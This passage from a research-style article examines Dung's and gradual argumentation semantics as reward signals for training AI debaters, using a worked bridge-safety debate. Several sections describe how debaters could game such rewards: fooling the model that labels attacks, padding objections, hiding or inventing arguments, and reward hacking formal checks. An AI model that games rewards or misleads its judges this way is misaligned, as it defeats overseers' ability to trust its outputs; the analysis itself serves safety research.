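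A follow-up test suggests that even the small model was not recognising the logic. Bricman and colleagues recombined the clauses and added or removed negations, while keeping the two forms intact. In one resulting argument, the dog barks if it detects no intruder, so its silence proves that it has detected one. This is valid but nonsensical as a description of dogs. Models of every size performed close to chance on the expanded set, and again when the team added other valid and invalid forms. The most likely explanation is that the models responded to how sensible an inference sounded. When the team deleted the "if" sentence from the original examples, small models got worse and large ones improved, perhaps because the large models already associated silent dogs with the absence of intruders and the extra sentence distracted them.

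These models were small even when Bricman and colleagues tested them, so the result is little guide to what the best current models can do. They cite work by Wei and colleagues in which performance on such tasks first fell as models grew, then recovered in the largest ones. But the model that Cakar and Kristensson chose in 2025 to label their pairs is not much larger than the largest one Bricman and colleagues tested, so the weakness could still matter when researchers choose a small model to keep costs down. Debaters trained on scores from a model with this weakness would learn to write sentences that sound as if they belong together, whether or not one follows from the other.

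### Fooling the model that draws the arrows

Baba and Chudziak's experiment, which used debate to label the arrows, gives some idea of how easily this could happen. A first model estimated how likely each label was for a pair of arguments. Two debaters then argued for the two most likely labels, and a judge chose between them. Debate helped when the first model was unsure, but when it was very confident, debate changed 49 labels, and 62% of those changes were for the worse. The first model had usually been right, and a debater persuaded the judge otherwise with a plausible counterargument. Over all 2,407 pairs, debate corrected 249 labels and made 236 correct ones wrong. Nobody had trained these debaters to mislead the judge, and the judge had instructions to penalise claims without a basis in the text.

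Training would reward debaters for exploiting such errors, and an obvious way to do so is through wording. Pietroń and colleagues found that a model's labels can depend on how the prompt phrases the question. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) tested four older models on 17 datasets for deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. The models did well on the dataset they had learned from and markedly worse on the others, because they relied partly on topic words that tend to appear in arguments. A debater might similarly learn that "this refutes the previous claim" reliably produces an attack arrow, and add the phrase to utterances that refute nothing.

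Debaters could therefore learn to fool this model as they fooled the judge in the DeepMind experiment. Using a semantics moves that weakness to an earlier step. This may still be an improvement, because whether b2 contradicts a2 is a narrower question than who won the debate, and a person can check a single arrow. But a long debate requires hundreds of these judgments, and the bridge debate shows that one wrong judgment at a critical point can change the result.

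### Formal checks as feedback

One way to make this model harder to fool is to train it against checks that a program can run. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (Betz, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter language model this way to reconstruct arguments from texts. The exercises range from marking the claims in a passage to translating its argument into logical formulas. About 40 automatic checks test, for example, whether the formulas are well formed, whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether every premise is needed, and whether the arrows in an argument map match the inferences spelled out elsewhere in the answer.

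The model writes several answers to each exercise and learns to prefer those that pass the checks. At first it could not solve some of the tasks, so Betz also trains it on its failures. For example, 57 is a wrong answer to 8 × 7 but a right answer when the instruction is to make a mistake, and training on both versions teaches the model the difference. The checks also produce detailed error messages, which the model uses to revise its answers.

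The model could not do logical reconstruction at first, but began to succeed after about 20 rounds of training. It never managed harder combinations of tasks, such as marking up a text and formalising it consistently. The gains also carried over poorly to ordinary conversation. When Betz gave the trained model a passage that used many statistics to argue that school uniforms reduce crime, it first replied that there was no argument to map.

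Betz names reward hacking as a risk of relying on checks like these, and validity is easy to satisfy. Almost any argument becomes valid if you add the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. Betz's own sample solution, about money in American elections, has a premise much like this. Adding such a premise is still useful in a debate because it states a hidden assumption that the opponent can then attack. To make a3 a valid argument for a1, Alice would have to add that any bridge that passes a load test is safe to reopen, which Bob could challenge. But the program checks only the logic, so Bob would have to find out for himself whether the premises are true.

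## Dung's semantics: accepted, rejected and undecided arguments

Once a model has drawn the graph, a semantics turns it into a result. Dung's semantics sort the arguments into accepted, rejected and undecided, based only on which arguments attack which. They give every attack the same force. They are easy to work through by hand, which makes it easy to see where they would fail as a reward.

### Positions that answer every attack

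Dung defines an argumentation framework as a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is the set of arguments and (A, B) in attacks means that A attacks B. In the bridge debate, AR contains the five utterances, and attacks contains (b1, a1), (a2, b1) and (b2, a2). The framework cannot represent the support that a3 gives to a1.

A set of arguments S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S. It defends an argument A if, for every B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so it doesn't contradict itself and has an answer to every attack. The set {b1, b2} is admissible, because only a2 attacks b1, and b2 attacks a2. The set {a1, a2} is conflict-free but not admissible, because b2 attacks a2 and neither a1 nor a2 attacks b2.

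The empty set is also admissible because it contains no arguments to defend, so admissibility alone doesn't determine which arguments to accept. Dung therefore defines four kinds of extension.

| Extension | Definition | Number in a finite graph |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | An admissible set that contains every argument it defends | One or more |
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension | Exactly one |
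| Preferred | An admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | One or more |
| Stable | A conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it | Any number, including none |

Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* describes an equivalent approach that labels every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". In a complete labelling, an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Every other argument is undecided. To turn an extension into a labelling, we label its members in, the arguments they attack out, and the rest undecided. The labels suit a reward better than the extension alone because they distinguish rejected arguments from undecided ones.

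These definitions describe what a reasonable person could accept given the available arguments. Dung conceded that nobody can formally prove such a theory correct, so he supported it with examples. They show that the theory reproduces known solutions in game theory and earlier systems for reasoning with incomplete information, but they don't test whether accepted arguments tend to be true.

### Labelling the bridge debate

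We can find the grounded extension in three steps:

1. Label an argument in if all its attackers are out. At the start, this applies to arguments with no attackers.
2. Label an argument out if any of its attackers is in.
3. Repeat until no label changes, then label everything left undecided.

In the bridge debate, nothing attacks b2 or a3, so both are in. Since b2 attacks a2, a2 is out. Every attacker of b1 is now out, so b1 is in. Since b1 attacks a1, a1 is out. The grounded extension is {b1, b2, a3}.

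Dung's own definition of the grounded extension is the least fixed point of a function F, where F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The least fixed point is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Applying F to the empty set gives {b2, a3}, the arguments that nothing attacks. Applying F again gives {b1, b2, a3}, and a third application changes nothing, so this set is the grounded extension.

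The root claim is out, and Bob is right that the bridge is unsafe, so the semantics favours the correct side. Argument a3, which cites the load test, is in but has no effect on a1. Alice could cite ten more load tests and a1 would still be out. This protects against one kind of padding, but it leaves out evidence that a sensible judge would want to consider.

Leaving out support discards much of what people do when they argue. *Arguing with Doubt* (Müller, 2024) cites an analysis of six debate collections in which 62% of the relations between claims were inferences, 23% were rephrasings and only 15% were conflicts. Some of those inferences link a premise to a conclusion within a single argument, so the graph needs no arrow for them, but Müller cites further evidence that not all of them do.

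Müller also objects to the rule that one must accept any argument nobody attacks. In ordinary discussion, people can doubt a claim and ask for evidence without having a counterargument. Müller's own semantics allow such doubt, but using them to produce rewards would again require a judge, either a person or a model, to decide which claims to doubt.

The simplest utterance reward based on these labels would give 1 for each argument labelled in and 0 for any other. Bob would earn 2 and Alice 1. But a3, which changed nothing, would get the same reward as b2, which decided the debate. And if the model that draws the graph missed the attack from b2 on a2, Alice would earn 3 and Bob 1.

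### The advantage of the last word

Running the algorithm after every turn shows how the result changes during the debate.

| Latest utterance | Arguments in | Arguments out | Root claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a1 | none | in |
| b1 | b1 | a1 | out |
| a2 | a1, a2 | b1 | in |
| b2 | b1, b2 | a1, a2 | out |
| a3 | b1, b2, a3 | a1, a2 | out |

Each attack reverses the status of the root claim. If the debate had ended after three turns, Alice would have won with a false statement about the inspection report. In any debate where each utterance attacks only the one before it, the root claim is in after an odd number of utterances and out after an even number, whatever the utterances contain. With a fixed number of turns, the same side would win every such debate, and a model would learn nothing from the constant reward.

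Bob's position is even better if he speaks last and attacks the root claim directly. No argument can answer his final utterance, so it is in and a1 is out, regardless of what came before. Speaking last helps Alice less, because if two of Bob's objections are still standing, a reply to one won't save a1.

In Dung's theory, the framework already contains every relevant argument, so an argument with no attackers is one that nobody can answer. In a debate transcript, the last argument may have no attackers only because the debate ran out of turns. Removing the turn limit would help if debaters stopped when they had no good reply, but a debater rewarded for attacking has no reason to stop.

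Alice also gets no partial credit. If Bob raises three objections and she refutes two, the root claim is out, just as it would be if she had refuted none. Bob needs only one objection to survive, so he has a reason to raise as many as he can.

A yes-or-no reward can work well, as it did for the DeepMind solver trained on known answers. But that reward was tied to correctness, whereas a debater could change the root claim's status more often just by producing sentences that count as attacks.

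### Two arguments that attack each other

Suppose Alice says that the bridge passed its last inspection (p), and Bob says that it failed (q). If p and q attack each other, neither can be in until the other is out, so the algorithm stops without labelling either one in or out. Both are undecided, and the grounded extension is empty.

The complete extensions are the empty set, {p} and {q}. The last two are also preferred and stable, because p and q each defend themselves by attacking the other. Dung's example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably was one because he was a Quaker. In such a case, grounded semantics accepts neither argument, while preferred semantics gives two incompatible extensions.

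A reward based on preferred semantics would therefore need a further rule to decide which arguments succeed. Under credulous acceptance, an argument succeeds if it is in at least one extension, so both p and q would succeed. Under sceptical acceptance, it must be in every extension, so both would fail. Either way, the debate is a draw, however good Bob's evidence is. Preferred semantics can also accept larger sets of arguments that defend themselves in a loop.

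A debater who is losing might aim for a draw, and an unsupported denial can earn a draw or even a win, depending on how attacks are modelled. When b1 is in, the root claim, a1, is out. Suppose Alice denies that there is a crack but gives no reason. If her denial and b1 attack each other, both become undecided, and so does a1. If arguments can attack only earlier ones, her denial is in, b1 is out and a1 is in, so she wins.

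That convention also means that Dung's semantics all give the same result. In a finite graph without loops, the grounded extension is the only complete extension, the only preferred one and the only stable one, and no argument is undecided. Alfano and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues build graphs of this kind, and the bridge debate is also one.

Stable semantics can be a particularly bad source of reward when the graph contains loops. An argument that attacks itself can't belong to a conflict-free set, and if nothing else attacks it, no stable extension exists. Dvořák and Dunne point out in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* that under the usual definition of sceptical acceptance, every argument is then accepted, because it is trivially in all of the extensions. A debater could therefore make all its other arguments count as accepted by adding one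 self-contradictory argument. Requiring at least one extension to exist would prevent this, but the debate would then have no winner.

### What each semantics costs to compute

Dvořák and Dunne collect results on how hard it is to decide whether a given argument is acceptable.

| Semantics | In at least one extension? | In every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
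| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Problems in P can be solved in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P-complete problems are the hardest problems in P, which suggests that splitting the work among many processors won't speed them up much. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers are easy to verify, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "no" answers are easy to verify. Theorists believe that no algorithm solves either kind quickly in every case. They also believe that Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and would remain hard even with a device that solved any NP problem in one step.

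The grounded extension is quick to compute because every application of F before the last adds at least one argument. A graph with n arguments therefore needs at most about n applications, each of which only requires checking the attacks. Dvořák and Dunne credit the hardness results for stable and preferred semantics to Dimopoulos and Torres (1996), except for sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, which Dunne and Bench-Capon (2002) settled. The results for complete semantics come from Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2005), and Dvořák and Woltran (2011) showed which of the easy problems are P-complete.

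Preferred semantics is hard to compute because each pair of arguments that attack each other can create a choice between them. Twenty separate pairs give 2^20 preferred extensions, more than a million. A standard proof uses such pairs to represent a logical formula whose clauses each need at least one true part. For each variable, one argument represents the variable being true and another represents it being false, and the two attack each other. Each clause has an argument representing its failure, which is attacked by every variable argument that would satisfy the clause. All the clause arguments attack one last argument, which represents the whole formula being true. That last argument is in some preferred extension exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way to check whether it is in one would also quickly solve Boolean satisfiability, a famously hard problem in logic.

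None of this matters much for debate training. A debate with 25 arguments has about 34 million subsets, few enough for a computer to check them all, and if the attacks form no loops, the grounded algorithm gives the answer almost instantly. Asking a language model about each of the 300 pairs of arguments would take far more computation.

### Acceptance as a game

We can also define acceptance through a game, which sounds much closer to debate training than applying a rule to a fixed graph. Caminada describes a game in which a proponent defends an argument against an opponent, and the proponent can win exactly when that argument is in the grounded extension.

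The proponent begins by claiming that an argument has to be the case. The opponent replies that an attacker of this argument can't be ruled out. The proponent must answer with an argument that attacks the attacker, and so on. The opponent has to concede an argument after retracting all its attackers, and has to retract an attacker after conceding something that attacks it. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the original argument. If either player brings up an argument that has already come up, the proponent loses, because the proponent has the burden of proof.

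If the proponent claims b1, the opponent raises a2 and the proponent answers with b2. Nothing attacks b2, so the opponent concedes it, retracts a2 and concedes b1. If the proponent claims a1 instead, the opponent raises b1, the proponent answers with a2, and the opponent raises b2. The proponent has no reply and loses. When two arguments attack each other, the proponent can't defend either one without repeating an argument, so neither is in the grounded extension.

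A single win is enough to prove acceptance in this game because the opponent can't concede an argument while any attacker remains unanswered. An older version, the Standard Grounded Game, follows only one line of attack and reply. There the proponent may win because the opponent chose a weak objection over a better one, so proving acceptance requires a winning strategy, a plan that covers every objection the opponent could choose. In one family of graphs that Caminada describes, such a plan for 44 arguments has 2,048 branches, while the newer game takes 88 moves.

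In debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, the debaters follow one path and rely on the opponent to choose the most damaging reply, much as in the older game. If Bob picks the wrong objection and Alice refutes it, the root claim is accepted even though a better objection would have defeated it, because the graph contains only the arguments the debaters made.

Preferred semantics has its own game, with a lower standard. The proponent only has to show that some coherent position includes the argument, while the opponent tries to lead the proponent into a contradiction, as in Socratic questioning. The proponent can win this game whether defending p or q. A training signal based on it would reward debaters for taking defensible positions, which is easier than being right.

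### When the players build the graph

The match between games and semantics depends on a fixed graph that both players can see. In training, the debaters create the graph as they speak, from arguments they remember, work out or invent. Caminada notes that when each player has private knowledge, both learn information during the discussion, and the rules need further constraints.

Caminada and Sakama, in *On the Issue of Argumentation and Informedness*, show that the wrong side can win a discussion even if nobody invents anything. They compare the winner with the side that would be right if the players pooled their arguments. In one example, the two differ because neither player has both the decisive argument and a reason to use it.

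To make the example concrete, suppose one player relies on an inspector's report. This player knows that the inspector's licence had lapsed, but has also seen a letter renewing it. The opponent knows that the official who signed the letter had no power to renew licences, but doesn't know that this inspector's licence had lapsed. If they pooled what they know, the renewal would be invalid, the lapsed licence would count against the report, and the opponent would be right. In the discussion, however, the first player has no reason to mention the lapse and the opponent can't, so the report stands.

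Another of their examples involves dishonesty. A player sincerely defends a claim, then learns something from the opponent that shows it is wrong. The player has one reply left and knows a fact that refutes it, but uses the reply anyway, hoping the opponent doesn't know that fact. The opponent doesn't, and the player wins. Caminada and Sakama describe many current formalisms as "relatively static" because they were not designed for discussions in which new information keeps arriving.

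Training one model to play both sides, as the DeepMind team did, should make these failures less common. The two debaters draw on the same knowledge, so an argument available to one is usually available to the other. But a debater can still miss an argument, and it can still bluff. In the bridge debate, Alice invents her claim about the report, and an opponent without the serial number could not disprove it.

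### When it pays to hide an argument

Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies how to write rules that lead self-interested players to a good result. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies it to Dung's framework. Each player has a private set of arguments and chooses which to reveal. All the players reveal their arguments at once, and the grounded extension of the combined graph determines which arguments are accepted. The rule is strategy-proof if revealing everything is each player's best choice, whatever the others do.

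In Rahwan and Larson's model, players want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. They can hide arguments but not invent them, because an outside verifier would catch any invention and remove the player responsible. Rahwan and Larson compare this to a court disregarding a witness who has committed perjury.

A player can still gain by hiding an argument. Suppose that player X holds arguments 1, 4 and 5, player Y holds 2, and player Z holds 3. Argument 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks both 4 and 5. If everyone reveals everything, arguments 1 and 3 are in, and X has one success. If X hides argument 1, then 2 is in, 3 is out, and both 4 and 5 are in, so X has two successes.

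X can gain by hiding argument 1 because X's arguments undermine each other through the other players' arguments. One argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second, such as the path from 1 through 2 and 3 to 4. Rahwan and Larson prove that the rule is strategy-proof if no player holds arguments that attack each other directly or indirectly. They also state the converse, that the rule is strategy-proof only under this condition, but their proof relies on the example above, and the converse doesn't hold for every graph. For example, if X held only arguments 1 and 4, X would gain nothing by hiding argument 1, because X would have one success either way.

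Debaters usually care about winning one point rather than maximising the number of their arguments that are accepted. A year later, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, gave each player a single "focal" argument that the player wants accepted and uses the others only to help. If X's focal argument is 4, hiding argument 1 now turns a loss into a win, even without argument 5.

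Their exact condition for strategy-proofness is that, for every player and whatever the others reveal, a focal argument that fails when the player reveals everything must also fail when the player hides any arguments. This nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness, and Rahwan and colleagues admit that it is difficult to apply. They therefore prove a simpler sufficient condition, that no player holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks that player's own focal argument. This condition isn't necessary, because if X also held an argument that attacked 3 and had no attackers, X could reveal everything and still win.

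They then removed the verifier and let players invent arguments. The exact condition stays the same, except that it now covers any set of arguments the player might present, including false ones. The sufficient condition now also requires that players have no useful arguments to invent: no argument outside a player's own set may directly or indirectly defend the focal argument, where an indirect defence is a path with an even number of arrows.

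Language models trained to debate are unlikely to meet either part of the theorem's condition. The condition covers everything a debater could have said, and a model that plays both sides can usually think of objections to its own position. In the bridge transcript, nothing Alice says attacks a1, even indirectly, but if she knows about the crack, she does better to keep quiet about it whenever Bob might fail to mention it.

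The ban on useful inventions does not hold even within the transcript. If Alice knows that her claim about the report is false, she does not honestly hold a2. Yet a2 defends her focal argument, a1, by attacking b1, which attacks a1. A debater can invent a reply of this kind to almost any objection, and a language model can write one in seconds. A verifier that caught every invention would restore the easier setting, but anyone who had such a verifier could use it to judge the debate directly.

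Letting the players take turns instead of revealing everything at once wouldn't be enough either. Rahwan and colleagues study simultaneous revelation because of the revelation principle, by which any equilibrium of a more complicated procedure has an equivalent in which players truthfully reveal what they hold. If honesty isn't always best in the simple procedure, no order of speaking can guarantee the outcome that full honesty would produce.

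Debate training doesn't strictly need strategy-proofness, which requires honesty to be the best strategy even against opponents who overlook obvious points. It only needs honesty to be the best strategy against a capable opponent. Bob was capable enough to answer a2 with the serial number, but he also needed another turn to do so, and whether he gets one depends on the debate format.

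## Gradual semantics: how strong each argument is

A gradual semantics gives each argument a numerical strength, usually between 0 and 1, instead of a label. Attacks lower an argument's strength, and in graphs with support arrows, support raises it. In *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks*, Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex (2026) consider such semantics more appropriate than Dung's for decisions that need fine-grained comparisons between arguments. Debate training also needs such comparisons, so that a small improvement to an utterance raises its reward.

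### Partial credit

The simplest gradual rule, the h-categorizer, uses only attacks:

s(a) = 1 / (1 + Σ s(b)),

where s(a) is the strength of argument a and the sum runs over the arguments b that attack it. With no attackers, the strength is 1. One attacker of strength 1 cuts it to 0.5, and two cut it to 0.333.

Suppose Bob raises three objections to the root claim and Alice refutes them one at a time. Under the h-categorizer, the root claim starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.286 after one refutation, 0.333 after two and 0.4 after all three, because each unanswered refutation halves the strength of the objection it attacks. Alice gets some credit for each refutation, which she would not under Dung's semantics.

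However, she never recovers everything she lost, because a refuted objection keeps half its strength. Under Dung's semantics, it would be out and have no effect on the root claim. Three refuted objections from Bob lower the root claim to 0.4, while a single unanswered one lowers it only to 0.5.

The h-categorizer also reduces the advantage of the last word. In a debate where each utterance attacks the one before it, the strength of the root claim goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.667, 0.6 and 0.625, and settles near 0.618. It still rises when Alice speaks and falls when Bob does, but by less each time. A final attack directly on the root claim keeps its full effect.

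### Adding base scores and support

So far, every argument has started out equally strong. Libman, Oren and Yun (2026), in *Bases for Weighted Gradual Semantics and Inverse Problems in Argumentation Theory*, study a weighted h-categorizer, which replaces the 1 on top of the fraction with the argument's base score τ(a). They also study a max-based rule, which counts only the strongest attacker:

s(a) = τ(a) / (1 + max s(b)).

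Neither formula accounts for support. In *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) showed that the rules proposed for graphs with both attacks and supports share a two-step form. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number. An influence function then uses that number to move the argument's strength up or down from its base score.

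DF-QuAD, short for Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate, is one of the most popular of these rules. Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues (2024), in *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs*, set out its definition, which is equivalent to the following. Combine the attackers b into v⁻ and the supporters c into v⁺:

v⁻ = 1 − ∏ (1 − s(b)), v⁺ = 1 − ∏ (1 − s(c)).

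Then compare the two:

- if v⁻ ≥ v⁺, s(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) × (v⁻ − v⁺)
- if v⁺ > v⁻, s(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × (v⁺ − v⁻)

The strengths combine by the same formula as the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Two attackers of strength 0.5 combine to 0.75, and a third of the same strength raises this to 0.875. If an argument has no attackers, v⁻ is 0, and the corresponding value for supporters is 0 if it has no supporters.

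Quadratic energy, the other popular rule, adds strengths up instead. It takes the total strength of the supporters minus that of the attackers, E = Σ s(c) − Σ s(b), and computes

s(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × h(E) − τ(a) × h(−E),

where h(x) is x² / (1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise. Because of the squaring, a narrow margin has very little effect. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a claim about a carbon tax has a base score of 0.7, a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.6. Quadratic energy raises the claim only to 0.71, while DF-QuAD would raise it to 0.76.

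The Euler-based rule uses the same E but a different influence function, s(a) = 1 − (1 − τ(a)²) / (1 + τ(a) × e^E). The choice of rule can greatly change an argument's strength. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a claim about AI and jobs has a base score of 0.5, one strong attacker (0.9) and two weak supporters (0.1 and 0.2). The claim's strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under the Euler-based rule.

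### The bridge debate in numbers

In the table below, every argument in the bridge debate has a base score of 0.5 under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. The h-categorizer has no base scores and ignores the support from a3.

| Argument | H-categorizer | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| b2 (the serial number matches) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a2 (the report concerned another bridge) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
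| b1 (inspectors found a crack) | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.431 |
| a3 (the bridge passed a load test) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a1 (the bridge is safe) | 0.6 | 0.5625 | 0.502 |

If all base scores are 1, the max-based rule gives the same values as the h-categorizer, because no argument here has more than one attacker.

Under DF-QuAD, the false root claim, a1, ends up above its base score and is the strongest argument in the debate. Nothing attacks b2, so it keeps its base score of 0.5 and reduces a2 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In turn, a2 reduces b1 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The root claim has an attacker, b1, of strength 0.375 and a supporter, a3, of strength 0.5. The supporter is stronger by 0.125, so a1 rises by half of that, to 0.5625.

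Although Bob has refuted a2, it keeps half its base score and still weakens b1. a3 keeps its full strength because nobody attacked it, but that may only be because the debate ended there. As a result, the crack in the girder counts for less than the load test.

Changing the base score shared by all the arguments doesn't help. If all five start at x, the root claim ends at x + x²(1 − x)², which is above x for every x between 0 and 1. If all base scores are exactly 1, a2 falls to 0 and b1 returns to 1, but a3's support then cancels b1's attack and the root claim stays at 1. Without support arrows, DF-QuAD with base scores of 1 would reproduce Dung's labels on any graph without loops, with 1 for in and 0 for out. In the bridge debate, adding one supporter changes the root claim from rejected to fully accepted.

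Quadratic energy produces a smaller version of the same error because it squares a margin of only 0.069. The Euler-based rule gives the root claim a strength of 0.511. A threshold of 0.5 would classify the bridge as safe under all three rules.

We can also follow the root claim through the debate, as we did with Dung's labels.

| Latest utterance | H-categorizer | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
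| a1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| a2 | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.431 |
| b2 | 0.6 | 0.3125 | 0.422 |
| a3 | 0.6 | 0.5625 | 0.502 |

Before a3 is added, every rule in the table scores the root claim below its starting value, as it should. But under DF-QuAD, b2, the reply that exposes Alice's false statement, lowers the root claim's score by only 0.0625, while a3 raises it by 0.25. With these base scores, the effect of an attack halves with each step away from the root claim. A debater therefore gains more from making a new argument about the root claim than from winning the current exchange.

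### Properties as promises about reward

Theorists compare these rules by the properties they satisfy. Mossakowski and Neuhaus regard some properties as essential to any well-behaved rule and others as philosophical choices, and they doubt that everyone will agree on one rule. If strength serves as a reward, each property guarantees something about how debaters will be rewarded.

| Property | What it requires | What it promises |
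|---|---|---|
| Stability | An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score | An utterance that nobody answers earns its full base score |
| Balance | An argument whose attackers and supporters are equally strong keeps its base score | Equally strong support cancels an attack |
| Monotonicity | More or stronger attackers never raise an argument's strength, and more or stronger supporters never lower it | Supporting your own claim never reduces its reward |
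| Unattacked above attacked | With equal base scores and no support, an argument without attackers is stronger than one with an attacker of nonzero strength | An utterance earns less once the opponent attacks it |
| Duality | Attack and support have mirror-image effects | Attacking a claim is worth as much as defending one |
| Open-mindedness | Enough evidence can bring any argument arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 | No claim is safe from enough good objections |

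Some of these properties together produce the wrong result on the bridge, though each looks reasonable on its own. If a3 and b1 start out equal, a3 must end up stronger, because b1 has an attacker and a3 has none. Balance means that support and attack cancel exactly when they are equally strong, so a3 more than cancels b1. Any rule with these properties that also rewards the stronger side will raise the root claim, no matter how good the evidence for the crack is. Alice therefore only has to weaken Bob's objection slightly, not refute it, and add one supporting remark that he doesn't attack.

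DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule all satisfy balance, according to *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026). *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025), which covers arguments with explicit premises, relies on aggregation and influence functions that satisfy balance and monotonicity.

Monotonicity also has a strict version, in which any advantage in base score, attackers or supporters must make an argument stronger. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) reports that quadratic energy satisfies the strict version and DF-QuAD satisfies only the ordinary one. If argument strength is the reward, strict monotonicity means that every additional supporter increases it, which encourages debaters to pad their arguments.

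Alfano and Greco's paper lists DF-QuAD as failing both monotonicity and open-mindedness, but Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, classes it as open-minded. They probably define open-mindedness differently, because the behaviour is easy to check. Once an argument has one attacker and one supporter of strength 1, v⁻ and v⁺ are both 1 and its strength equals its base score, however many other attackers and supporters are added. A second objection of strength 1 would therefore not increase Bob's reward.

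Even where monotonicity holds, it only governs how an argument's direct attackers and supporters affect that argument. An argument can influence the root claim along several paths, some helpful and some harmful. Kampik and colleagues note that a small increase in such an argument's base score may strengthen an argument it influences, while a further increase weakens that argument. A debater who improves an utterance could therefore lose reward.

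The Euler-based rule breaks duality and open-mindedness. An argument of strength 0.8 that supports a claim with a base score of 0.5 raises it to 0.65, but the same argument attacking the claim lowers it only to 0.39, so defenders have an advantage. Under quadratic energy, the two values are 0.70 and 0.30. The Euler-based rule also never lets a strength fall below the square of the base score. A claim that starts at 0.9 stays above 0.81 under any attack, and a claim that starts at 1 cannot lose strength. If a debater found a way to get a base score of 1 for an utterance, perhaps by writing it in a style that the scoring model rates highly, no reply could lower its strength.

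### Few good objections or many bad ones

The remaining choice is how to weigh the quality of attackers against their number. The max-based rule considers only quality. At the other extreme, Libman and colleagues describe a card-based rule that puts number first:

s(a) = τ(a) / (1 + n + m),

where n is the number of attackers with a base score above 0 and m is their average strength. Two feeble attackers always do more damage than one perfect attacker under this rule. The h-categorizer allows quality and number to compensate for each other, so two attackers of strength 0.5 do the same damage as one of strength 1.

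Libman and colleagues apply all three rules to the same graph of four arguments, with the same base scores. One argument has by far the highest base score, 0.92, but the other three attack it and it also attacks itself. It ranks first under the max-based rule, second under the h-categorizer and last under the card-based rule.

The max-based rule would remove Bob's incentive to raise three bad objections. With all base scores at 1, the root claim would score 0.667 after Alice had refuted all three, compared with 0.5 after one unanswered objection. But the rule would also take away her partial credit, because the root claim would stay at 0.5 until she had refuted all three. A rule that rewards her for each refutation has to count more than the strongest objection, and then Bob can again gain by raising more objections.

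Rules that add up the strengths of attackers and supporters can be very sensitive to how many there are. In Potyka's example, an argument and its attackers all have a base score of 0.9. Under quadratic energy, one attacker lowers the argument's strength to about 0.50, and ten lower it to about 0.01. If the same rule is changed to count only the strongest attacker and supporter, ten attackers lower the strength no more than one does.

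Alfano and Greco's team object that quadratic energy depends only on the difference between support and attack. If a claim has a base score of 1 and every other argument in the graph has strength 1, two attackers and no supporters reduce the claim to 0.2. Seven attackers and five supporters also reduce it to 0.2, although that dispute is much more even. Their modified rule shrinks the difference when the combined total of support and attack is large, and gives 0.9 in the second case. In the bridge debate, that rule would put the root claim at 0.50001, which is nearly neutral but still on the wrong side of 0.5.

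### When the graph has loops

In a graph without loops, each of the rules above gives exactly one answer. The computation starts with the arguments that have no incoming arrows and works towards the root claim, so each argument needs only one calculation.

When a graph contains loops, an argument's strength can depend on itself. The usual method is to start from the base scores, apply the rule to every argument at once, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. For attack-only graphs, Libman and colleagues prove that the h-categorizer, the max-based rule and the card-based rule converge to a unique set of strengths, whatever the starting values. Take arguments p and q from the previous section, which attack each other. The h-categorizer gives both a strength of 0.618. If p has a base score of 0.5 and q has 1, the weighted version gives p 0.28 and q 0.78. Better evidence can therefore break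 the tie if the base scores reflect it.

Strengths are not guaranteed to settle on graphs that combine loops with support. Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that no rule that adds up strengths can settle on every graph, and this includes quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule. In an example from Potyka, two arguments each attack themselves and support each other, and both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy end up alternating between two sets of values. DF-QuAD always settles if all base scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 and no argument has more than one incoming arrow, but few debates are that simple.

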